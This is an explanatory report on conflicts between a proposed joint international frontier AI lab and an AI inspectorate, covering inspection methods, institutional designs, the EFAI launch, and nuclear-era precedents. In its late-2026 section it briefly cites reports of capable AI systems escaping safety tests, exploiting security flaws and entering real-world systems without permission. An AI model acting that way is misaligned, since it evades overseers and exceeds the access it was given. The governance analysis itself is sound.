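# Conflicts between a joint frontier AI lab and an international inspection regime

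## What would a joint lab and an inspectorate each do?

Some plans for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) call for two new international institutions, a joint lab and an inspectorate. Several states would own or oversee the lab and use it to build the most capable AI systems together. The inspectorate would check whether AI projects follow agreed rules, look for unsafe projects outside the lab, and report any that break the rules. No such pair of institutions exists as of December 2026.

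A joint lab and an inspectorate would need each other. States have little reason to share a lab if a company or a rival government can build the same systems in private, so inspectors would have to look for those projects. Inspectors need colleagues who understand the newest systems, and a joint lab would employ many of the people who do. But the closer the two bodies are, the more reason inspectors have to be lenient with the lab, and the more easily staff, secrets and dangerous methods pass between them.

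Most of the evidence on such conflicts comes from older institutions. CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to build machines too expensive for any one of them. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and also inspects nuclear sites. Its safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to try to detect anyone diverting nuclear material to weapons.

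### Frontier models and what they take to build

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Developers train one by feeding vast amounts of text, images and other data through a network of numerical parameters and adjusting those parameters until the network performs well. The trained parameters, called the model's weights, are stored in a large file. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model.

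A rule about frontier models has to define which models it covers. One option is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis preferred to define frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmark tests. The choice matters to inspectors because they can estimate computation during a run, from the number of chips and the hours they work, but can't obtain a benchmark score until there is a model to test.

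Computing power is the hardest ingredient to get. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, called it the big bottleneck in an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings (transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*). Larger models need more of it, and so do experiments, because a new idea that hasn't been tested at a reasonable scale may fail in the main system. A lab therefore needs many more chips than its final training run requires. Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025) reports that only a few technology giants have them. *CERN for AI*, a design for a European lab by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, allots €30–35 billion over three years to competitive computing infrastructure.

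A joint AI lab might turn money into research capacity faster than CERN did. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points out that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building CERN's largest accelerator, while an AI lab can add chips and servers in modules. A joint lab would still need scarce chips, training data and researchers whom private companies also want to hire.

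Companies also keep their data, model designs and engineering methods secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because anyone who steals the weights gets the finished model without paying for the training. In his essay, Hassabis recommends strong internal cybersecurity and vetting key staff, but he told Stebbings that open-source developers usually need only about six months to work out and rebuild the ideas behind frontier systems. That estimate applies to companies that sell their models to the public. Ideas might leak more slowly from a sealed government facility, though nobody has run one for AI and measured the difference.

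### Why states might build together

The usual argument for a joint lab is that states that shared one would have less need to race each other. Hassabis told Axios at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that a race makes the technology harder to keep safe, and that rules work only if most nations accept them (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*). States with a joint lab could slow down to study a problem without losing the lead, provided that no serious rival remained outside.

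Supporters also cite cost and independence from business. Chatham House lists goods that profit-seeking firms may undersupply, such as tests of a model's reliability and tools for auditing it. It also lists arguments against a joint lab, including the delays and overruns of big science projects and the rivalry between the United States and China, where most leading AI labs are. A public lab without the best models of its own would also depend on companies for access to theirs, and those companies could come to dominate it.

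Supporters disagree about what the lab would do. Some want it to study safety and leave others to build powerful systems. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a much broader role that includes researching how models work and how to make them reliable, scaling up promising approaches into cutting-edge systems, developing applications for social problems, and working on hardware. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, slightly prefers "CERN for AI" to "Manhattan Project for AI", and also mentions ITER and the International Space Station as analogies.

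An inspectorate's concern with a joint lab depends heavily on what the lab does. A lab that only tests other people's models is a modest concern, mainly because it may hold copies of them. A lab that trains frontier models belongs on the list of sites to inspect, probably near the top. The most difficult case is an exclusive lab, a joint lab permitted to do work that is forbidden to everyone else. Inspectors would have to enforce that ban on others while also judging whether the lab's own project was safe.

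### What inspectors would examine

Data centres are the obvious place to begin inspections. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes proposals to monitor advanced chips and verify their safe use, much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Inspectors can count and trace chips, as they can uranium, and a large data centre uses enough electricity to be hard to hide. But while a laboratory can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, a chip looks the same whether it was used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

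Inspectors would therefore need to know how the chips had been used. For a large training run, they might ask how many chips the developer used and for how long, how much computation the run took in total, and whether that total crossed a compute threshold. They would have to check the developer's answers against other evidence, such as records from the hardware.

Inspectors would use test results to learn what the finished model can do. The tests in Hassabis's 2026 plan for a US-led standards body cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to bypass safety controls. Inspectors could read a developer's own results or run separate tests. Running separate tests takes more skill and access, but it lets inspectors choose what to measure.

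Finally, inspectors would examine security by checking who can access the model weights, how the lab screens its staff, and whether anyone would notice if someone copied the weights out of the lab. Even if the lab follows every rule about training, a less careful group could steal the model and cause the harm those rules are meant to prevent.

None of this gives inspectors the power to close a project. Wasil explains that the IAEA inspects and weighs evidence but cannot punish a state, though it can refer a case to the UN Security Council. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can launch some inspections within 12 hours of giving notice, but it also relies on states for enforcement. After it suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, stricter measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia, which backed Syria, has a veto. A similar AI inspectorate would find and report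 violations, and governments, presumably including some of the joint lab's owners, would decide how to respond.

### Where the pairing comes from

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who later chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, set out an early proposal for a joint lab, which he called the "Island", in a *Financial Times* essay of April 2023. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), the essay's main demands were that companies cooperate instead of racing, spend more on safety and accept some government oversight. In Wasil's account of the Island, a joint international lab would study superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, inside a highly secure facility, and states would prohibit such research anywhere else. Wasil concludes that states would then need some way to detect unauthorised projects, and this is why the ban calls for an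 inspectorate.

In an October 2023 interview with The Guardian, Hassabis suggested both a joint lab and an inspectorate. He proposed starting with a scientific panel like the one that assesses climate research for the United Nations. After that he wanted "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", and perhaps an "equivalent one day of the IAEA, which actually audits these things". He added that none of these analogies applied directly to AI.

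At that stage his CERN was a place for safety research. By 2024 he was recommending a CERN for AI for the last few years of work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. This is a much bigger proposal because it puts the most consequential development work inside the lab. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him returning to the idea at Davos in January 2026, where he said it was "always my dream" that researchers would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near.

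Hassabis told Stebbings that he wanted an international body "maybe similar to the atomic agency", with national AI safety institutes feeding into it and testing models against agreed benchmarks. That body would audit models whose developers have come forward. Enforcing the ban in Hogarth's Island proposal would instead mean searching for hidden projects, which requires intelligence work, chip tracing and rights of entry. An inspectorate operating alongside an exclusive lab would have to both audit declared models and search for hidden projects.

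Other schemes for pooled development include the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) and the European Future AI Initiative. Governments have not even agreed on who should lead. When Hassabis called for a US-led body in July 2026, ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reported that China wanted a global AI organisation open to all countries.

### Three ways to connect them

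The simplest arrangement on paper is one organisation with two departments, the lab and the inspectorate, under a single director and a single budget. Such an organisation has a dual mandate, a duty both to promote a technology and to police it. The IAEA also has a dual mandate, and its record is the closest thing to a long trial of the idea. Inspectors could easily ask the lab's researchers what a suspicious training run might be for. But the director who has to sign a damaging report on the lab would also be responsible for the lab's success.

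States could instead set up two organisations, each with its own head, staff and budget, under one governing council. CERN's council is a possible model. Each member state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, but casts a single vote, and a simple majority decides. Chatham House regards this mixed membership as protection against special interests. It protects less well against an interest that all the members share, because the delegates who had approved billions in funding for a joint lab would also receive the inspectors' complaints about it.

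If the lab and the inspectorate were independent organisations, each would have its own treaty, members and money. A state could join the inspectorate without owning any part of the lab, so its delegates would have no investment to defend. Hassabis's analogy suggests this arrangement, since CERN and the IAEA have no common parent, but his remarks to The Guardian leave the question of control open. The disadvantage is that the inspectorate would have to hire its own experts in a field short of them, and negotiate for access to the lab as it would with any other developer. Separate treaties would also not remove all the overlap, because the same few powerful states would probably pay for most of both organisations.

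### Where the two would conflict

Favouritism is the most familiar danger. Suppose inspectors find the same security flaw at the joint lab and at a private company, but report the company to member states at once and give the lab six months to fix it quietly. If that became a habit, it would be a form of capture, in which an inspecting body comes to serve those it inspects, or its own parent organisation, instead of its public purpose.

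Staff movement can produce a similar result without any instruction from above. For example, an engineer might leave the lab after five years, join the inspectorate, and have to judge a safety system she designed with former colleagues. She may be the person best able to understand it, but she also has a personal reason not to report its failures.

Information passing between the inspectorate and the joint lab causes problems in both directions. In the clearest example, an inspector might visit a company and learn how it trains models at half the usual cost, while the joint lab is working on the same problem. If the method reaches the lab, the company loses a trade secret to a competitor, and other companies have a reason to keep inspectors out.

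The last conflict arises from the research itself, which can produce dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge that serves both permitted and forbidden ends. In his interview with Perrigo, Hassabis gave the example that systems able to find cures could also find toxins. A discovery about training would be more awkward for an inspectorate. If the joint lab found a way to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, its own work would become cheaper and easier to repeat. Once the method leaked, a hidden project could also use it and stay below the compute threshold that inspectors relied on to find it.

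## Who would inspect whom in the proposals for pooled AGI development?

The main proposals for pooled AGI development differ on whether the joint lab should have competitors. Hogarth's Island would have none, and neither would the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), whose member states would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced AI development. Plans written for Europe and other mid-sized powers would add a publicly backed lab to a field that private companies already lead.

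Five questions about each plan matter to inspectors: whether the lab is exclusive, who inspects outsiders, who inspects the lab, who pays for each body, and who sees whose secrets.

### A project that would license its own rivals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that covers most of these questions directly. The research organisation calls the plan work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. It proposes a body named Intelsat for AGI, modelled on the intergovernmental consortium that ran communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the systems.

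Under the plan's outline, members would ban every frontier training run outside the joint project. The draft treaty is slightly less strict. It would let a member train a model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations if Intelsat for AGI approved the run and the member accepted oversight. The oversight would verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful extent. Intelsat for AGI could change the threshold as methods improved.

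The organisation that owned the lab would also inspect outsiders. A company that wanted to train a large model would have to apply to its biggest competitor and describe its plans in enough detail for that competitor to judge them. If the project had hired OpenAI, Google might reasonably ask who would read its application, and the draft treaty has no rule about this.

Countries that stayed outside could still be "in good standing" if they had verifiably not tried to train above the threshold without permission. They would receive a share of the profits and paid access to some of the project's models. Countries that lost their good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the members. An adverse finding would therefore carry heavy penalties, but the draft doesn't specify who would verify compliance.

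Nobody outside the project would inspect the lab. The plan requires that models be extensively tested and secure against theft even by a state-level cyberattack, but it names no independent tester. A board of governors representing the countries that have invested most would supervise the lab. Votes would be allocated according to equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders a combined 15%, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, although companies would have no vote.

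Major decisions, which include enforcing the treaty and deciding whether a country is in good standing, need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any of them alone. If inspectors found a serious breach at an American data centre, enforcement would depend on American consent, much as action against Syria over chemical weapons depended on Russia's consent. The American share of the vote might also grow. If companies bought the whole 23%, and only shares held by countries counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough to take major decisions alone under the draft treaty. The outline also requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty omits this safeguard.

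Forethought's plan gives founders other than the United States some physical control over the project. Leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These controls are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has built AGI. A worried government could also use the kill switches to halt an unsafe training run, but the plan provides no inspectors to tell it that a run was unsafe.

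Members would fund the lab by buying equity and receive profits in proportion to their investment. The plan has no separate budget for inspection, so any inspectors would depend on money from shareholders who profit when the lab's training goes ahead and may lose money when a competitor's does.

### Labs that would have competitors

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a plan with a different purpose, which is to have "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are mid-sized economies with real strengths in AI but too little money or computing power to keep up alone. According to the paper, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Several of the paper's 29 authors are at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

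They argue that such states otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. If these states rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, worsen the service or cut it off. If they avoid those systems, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. The cost of avoiding both outcomes is rising quickly. The authors project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Members would share these costs and pool their researchers and data.

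This lab wouldn't be exclusive, because its members could not forbid American and Chinese companies to compete with it. They also could not inspect those companies without their governments' consent. According to Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000. An inspectorate confined to those six countries could have visited sites holding less than 6% of the combined total.

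The partnership would also try to avoid renting computers in non-member states or from foreign owners. The aim is independence, but this would also affect inspection. Members could enter the lab's data centres under their own laws, while outsiders who wanted reassurance about the lab would need an invitation or a treaty.

In *Frontier AI initiative*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind the *CERN for AI* design, discusses a smaller public-private project, a non-profit lab that France, Germany and the European Commission were planning. The lab would work on more reliable frontier models and hand successful ventures to private investors once they were self-sustaining. CFG thinks the lab's non-profit status would protect it from the pressure on commercial labs to "release or perish".

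CFG wants this lab to take on security-sensitive and dual-use work because such work needs "careful institutional oversight". Its recommendations for oversight concern the lab's own management, and include a board with both technical and political members and less reliance on consensus. A good board might well stop a reckless project, but it is also responsible for the lab's results, and CFG's brief doesn't propose an outside inspector to check on the board.

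The larger plan has a similar tension. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) based it on ARPA, the American defence research agency known for giving programme managers money and wide discretion, and added safeguards for safety and democratic accountability. CFG would put the researchers in a single hub and the computers in one to five others, with openness "where responsible" and security "where necessary". Companies could help pay for the lab after rigorous screening. An inspectorate would have at most six main sites to visit, but somebody would have to decide which parts of the work it could see.

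| Question | Forethought | Abecassis and colleagues | CFG, on the smaller European lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lab exclusive? | Nearly. Members need its approval for other runs above 10^27 operations | No. It would compete with American and Chinese developers | No. It would work alongside commercial labs |
| Who inspects outsiders? | The project that owns the lab. Silent on who verifies non-members | The partnership would have no authority over American or Chinese labs | Silent |
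| Who inspects the lab? | Its own board. Silent on any outside inspector | Members would govern it collectively | Its own board. Silent on any outside inspector |
| Who pays for each body? | Shareholders pay for the lab. Silent on a separate inspection budget | Members share the lab's costs | Public and private funders pay for the lab. Silent on inspection |
| Who sees whose secrets? | Applicants disclose plans to the project. Founders hold parts of the encrypted weights | Members pool data, and some companies may license theirs | Partners share projects. CFG warns of disputes over intellectual property and data |

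### The exemption problem

An exclusive joint lab would be exempt from the computation limit that binds everyone else, so inspectors could not use that limit to judge it. Suppose a treaty sets the limit at 10^27 operations and the lab plans a run of 10^28. If a private company planned the same run, inspectors would only have to show that it exceeded the limit. The lab's run would be legal, so inspectors would need other grounds for objecting to it. They might ask whether the lab has tested its previous model thoroughly enough, whether thieves could copy the weights, and what result would make the lab stop. Inspectors can't answer any of these questions by estimating computation, and the lab's experts could dispute the answers they reach.

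Inspectors would also have no similar lab to compare this one with. When they visit a company, they can draw on what they have seen at similar companies. But if only one lab is allowed to build systems above a certain power, only its staff will have watched such systems behave. They would probably help write the safety standard, and they would know the most about whether the lab had met it.

Forethought's draft treaty would let outsiders train large models, with approval, if those models did not gain the ability to automate much of AI research. The project would be building that ability deliberately, since it would aim for AGI and then superintelligence. Inspectors would have to recognise early signs of the ability in outsiders' models, and the best knowledge of those signs would be inside the project, which would be exempt from this limit. There would be many borderline cases, because a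 model that is good at programming and mathematics is likely to be useful in AI research too. The organisation deciding whether a competitor could continue in these cases would have a stake in the outcome.

States under the ban may see the exemption as mere privilege. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would also have reserved dangerous work for an international authority. Under the AI proposal, nine founding members would own 67% of the lab, and every other country would have to trust them. Forethought concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get some international control.

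Critics can also object that a model able to deceive its testers or help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether a company or a treaty organisation builds it. An exclusive lab might also bring the danger sooner. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place, and accepts that this would speed up AI development. Inspectors could end up stopping a modest run in one country while their own sponsors paid for a much larger one elsewhere.

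The reply is that danger depends partly on the conditions in which people work. A lab without legal competitors can spend three months investigating a strange test result, and Forethought gives this as a main reason for a monopoly. It expects AI to accelerate AI research at some point, which it calls an intelligence explosion, and thinks that being able to pause then, even for a few months at a time, could be hugely valuable. A monopoly could also develop less dangerous uses first and refuse to develop some others.

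This argument depends on the joint lab having a monopoly. Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founding member, and admits that its plan is less likely to include China than a project led by the United Nations would be. If China kept its own frontier programme, the joint lab would still be racing, and much of the case for its exemption would disappear. The lab's managers would then have time to be cautious if inspectors found that nobody else was close, but a reason to hurry if inspectors discovered a hidden project.

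Supporters also expect a joint lab to be more secure. A monopoly leaves fewer sets of frontier weights to protect, and governments can bring in counter-intelligence services that companies don't have. Forethought expects its plan to provide better security than private companies would, but possibly worse security than a project run by the United States alone, because more countries would be involved. CFG warns that valuable research would make a European lab a target for espionage. Even perfect protection against theft would not remove the risk that the model behaves dangerously while its owners are using it.

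These replies give some reason to expect an exclusive lab to be safer than several companies in a hurry. They don't show that any particular training run is safe, so they support an exemption from the ban much better than an exemption from inspection. The exemption could work like a licence, with conditions that inspectors check and a procedure for suspending it. Forethought proposes part of this, a responsible scaling policy that would match safeguards to what the models can do and would need a two-thirds vote. But the members who adopted the policy would also own the lab and decide whether it had complied.

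A lab with competitors largely avoids the exemption problem, because the same rules can apply to everyone. It also gives up the main benefit that supporters claim for an exclusive lab. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to reach the frontier, keep up with it and perhaps overtake it, which would add another serious competitor to the race. They say bridge powers have an advantage in reliable AI, and such a lab might compete more on reliability than on speed. The structure would not guarantee that, especially if members had funded the lab because they feared being left behind.

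### The position in late 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they want companies to test every such model before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They called this urgent, citing recent cases of capable AI systems escaping safety tests, exploiting security flaws and getting into real-world systems without permission.

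The signatories asked members of the United Nations to consider creating an international body that would set standards, verify compliance and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Verifying compliance is an inspectorate's central job, but a request to consider such a body does not commit any state to funding it or granting it rights of entry. Stanciuc also notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The United States and China have most of the data centres that inspectors would need to visit.

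Ten weeks later some of the same governments started a joint lab. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's announcement of 2 December, names Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission as the initiators of the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). EFAI combines public computing capacity with private investment. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), the lab will be a non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and says work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

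EFAI seems to have grown out of the Franco-German project that CFG discussed. In January, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the earlier project was due to launch in late March. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The project's early research priorities included reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. If EFAI keeps those priorities, inspectors would have reason to be interested in it, since the September statement was prompted partly by systems acting outside their tests.

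Whether EFAI will train frontier models is less certain. Its initial funding is about a thirty-fifth of the €35 billion that CFG wanted to spend on computing over three years, and well below the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for a single leading training run in 2028. Free time on public supercomputers will make the money go further, though, and research into new methods can matter without a record-breaking run. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the collaboration as a way to foster new European startups. A startup incubator would need much lighter inspection than a frontier lab.

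At least Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission appear on both lists. They asked for a body that could verify compliance, and they now back a lab that such a body might have to inspect. The Commission also already enforces EU rules on AI models. France helped to found the lab but did not sign the September statement.

The overlap need not be hypocritical, and a government that runs a lab may understand better than others why labs need checking. The September statement also provides a simple test of whether these governments will accept their own rules. If EFAI produces a frontier model, they could subject it to mandatory tests before release and give outside experts the same access to it that they want from companies. EFAI has an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie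 USA i Chinom* (2026). Such a committee can give valuable advice, but an inspector also needs the right to enter the lab, run tests and report the results to people who do not manage the lab.

The founders' reasons for building the lab could make them reluctant to grant those rights. At the Paris conference where they launched EFAI, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. Hürriyet Daily News reported that French president Emmanuel Macron said of the contest with those two countries, "we want to win this race". Governments that think this way may worry that international inspectors would slow their lab down or pass its methods to a rival.

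Governments could also use a European lab as leverage in negotiations with Washington. Forethought would invite Germany and the Netherlands, two of EFAI's founders, to help found its American-led project. It suggests that democratic allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, to win concessions from Washington. In the harshest version, they would threaten to cut corners on safety and race faster, or to sell model weights to China. EFAI's founders have made no such threat, but any government that did would be asking others to believe that its lab might behave recklessly while assuring inspectors that it would not.

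## Why put development and inspection in one organisation?

Under Forethought's plan, the organisation that owned the joint lab would also decide which large models its rivals could train. That is an obvious conflict of interest, but a serious argument for the arrangement dates from the first year of the atomic age.

In January 1946 a US State Department committee chaired by Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. They were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. They wanted a single international authority to own and develop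 the dangerous parts of the industry and to inspect everyone else.

### The argument of 1946

The consultants started with the plan most people had in mind, which was to ban atomic bombs and send inspectors to check that nobody was making them. But bombs and peaceful power needed mostly the same mines, factories and materials. A reactor could heat a city and also produce plutonium for a weapon. Inspectors who found a reactor would have to work out what its owner intended, and the owner could later change its mind.

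Such inspection would also take many people, by one estimate 300 inspectors to guard a single uranium enrichment plant. They would have to check individuals as well as accounts and instruments, including where scientists worked and probably what students were doing. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

They also doubted that good people would take inspection jobs. Most of the work would be auditing and looking for evidence of bad faith, and the report suggested it might attract the sort of man who had joined Prohibition squads. Airlines, by contrast, drew able young people because they were a growing business. If the inspecting body also developed atomic power and medical uses of radiation, its recruits would join a new field as well as police it.

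Even able inspectors would soon fall behind if they only inspected. The consultants wrote that nobody can search intelligently for a factory without having heard of the principle on which it works. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were easy to find because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but no law of nature required enrichment plants to be like that. If someone invented a process that needed only a small plant, the inspectors had to be among the first to know, so they had to do research themselves.

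Finally, the consultants argued that while nations ran dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give each a reason to cheat. They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do safer work under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because any uranium mine that the Authority didn't run would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

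An exclusive AI lab would bring some of the same simplicity, because any other training run above the compute threshold would be a violation. But the 1946 plan relied on the physical fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Chips have too many ordinary uses for a treaty to control them the way the consultants wanted to control uranium.

The boundary between safe and dangerous work was weaker than the consultants realised. They thought engineers could "denature" uranium and plutonium, leaving them useful in reactors but unfit for bombs without a major effort to purify them. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is not technically possible. Training methods that need less compute could similarly undermine a compute threshold. The consultants expected their boundary to move, and said that an agency unable to re-examine it would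 not deserve confidence. This is a good reason to keep inspectors close to researchers.

The report says much less about who would check the Authority. It asks for accountability to the United Nations and to individual states, and leaves the details for later. Its plan would also spread the plants among countries so that no nation could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. This addresses seizure by a government, the main danger in 1946, but not a model that behaves dangerously while in its owners' possession.

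### What Baruch changed, and why the plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented an American plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the outline of the consultants' scheme but made it more hawkish and friendlier to business, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. No state could veto the punishment of violators, which could include atomic attack. A survey of Soviet resources would come first. Baruch also had private industry mine and refine uranium, so the Authority would license or inspect much of the work it was originally going to do itself. This undid part of the original reasoning, since inspectors would again have to judge how other people were using their mines.

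The Soviet Union replied within days with its own plan, which would have banned atomic weapons, required their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect, and kept the veto. That December, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and they doubt that better policymaking would have saved it. One reason was the order of the steps, which let the United States keep making bombs while the Soviet Union revealed its uranium deposits. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of their research and their uranium, and that Washington wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to reciprocate. Inspections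 thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Stalin was in any case committed to building the weapon, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years.

The Authority never opened, so the episode can't show whether one organisation can both develop a technology and police it. But it suggests that a combined body is harder to agree on. The Soviet physicist D. V. Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation, warned that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American. A state might tolerate foreign influence over a lab or an inspectorate, yet refuse a body that owned the best technology and could also enter the state's own laboratories. Forethought's plan, with its American majority, is open to the same objection.

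Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical plans can become official policy in a crisis, but that support for them may be shallow. Baruch's team backed international control only while it required little sacrifice from the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case and differs from AI in important ways. Private companies lead AI development, and chips and software are harder to control than the nuclear supply chain. Enlarging a nuclear arsenal also adds little once a state can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point beyond which more capability stops being useful. The outlook is better now in one respect, because the great powers of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and saw more of their relations as zero-sum.

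### Inspection in return for benefits

The consultants knew that their plan would spread American knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that just explaining the plan to other governments could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that any system of international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, since the new agency would need to know what the Americans knew.

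Later nuclear diplomacy used shared knowledge as an incentive. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968, most member states agree to give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of weapons, and states without them objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots. Negotiators then added a commitment to exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes.

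Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Dane Swango argues that when the United States ratified the NPT, it had not committed to helping the states that gave up weapons. Stafford and Trager answer that the offer was essential to winning those states over, whatever the United States intended. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Boudreaux and colleagues explain the treaty differently. They argue that it became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the further spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be.

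The argument for combining the two bodies in AI is that an inspectorate alone has little to offer states. It can reassure a government that its neighbours are complying, but it can't provide medicines, software or profits. If the same organisation also ran a joint lab, a state that opened its data centres to inspectors could get access to the lab's models, training for researchers and tested safety methods.

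### When would a trailing state accept?

Stafford and Trager test this kind of bargain with a formal model. Two states, a leader and a laggard, both want to be first to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough large enough to change their strategic position. Until then they collect smaller discoveries, and the leader begins with more of them.

In each period, both states decide whether to do research. Research costs 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. It also has a probability φ of causing a failure, such as a serious accident, that costs each state λ. Every discovery earns α per period. The two states split this if both have the discovery, and otherwise the leader keeps all of it. Each new discovery by the more advanced state has a probability θ of being the breakthrough. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the loser loses κ.

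Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, sharing ends for good and the laggard is free to race.

The laggard accepts if it expects to do at least as well under the deal as in a race. It expects to gain knowledge at about the same rate either way, through the leader's gifts or its own research. Leaving aside timing and the extra everyday earnings it would get by overtaking the leader, the condition simplifies to:

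research costs saved + accident losses avoided ≥ chance of winning × (gain from winning + loss from being beaten)

These numbers are illustrative but keep the proportions of Stafford and Trager's numerical case. Suppose the laggard values winning at 20 and being beaten at −80, so the stakes are 100. If it races, it spends 20 on research and loses 5 to accidents. The deal saves it that 25, so it should accept if its chance of winning the race is 25% or less.

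| Laggard's position | Chance of winning | Deal saves | Racing is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close behind | 40% | 25 | 40 | Race |
| Further behind | 15% | 25 | 15 | Accept |
| Further behind, then receives a method that improves its chances | 35% | 25 | 35 | Race |
| Further behind, then receives a method that cuts its research costs to 8 | 15% | 13 | 15 | Race |

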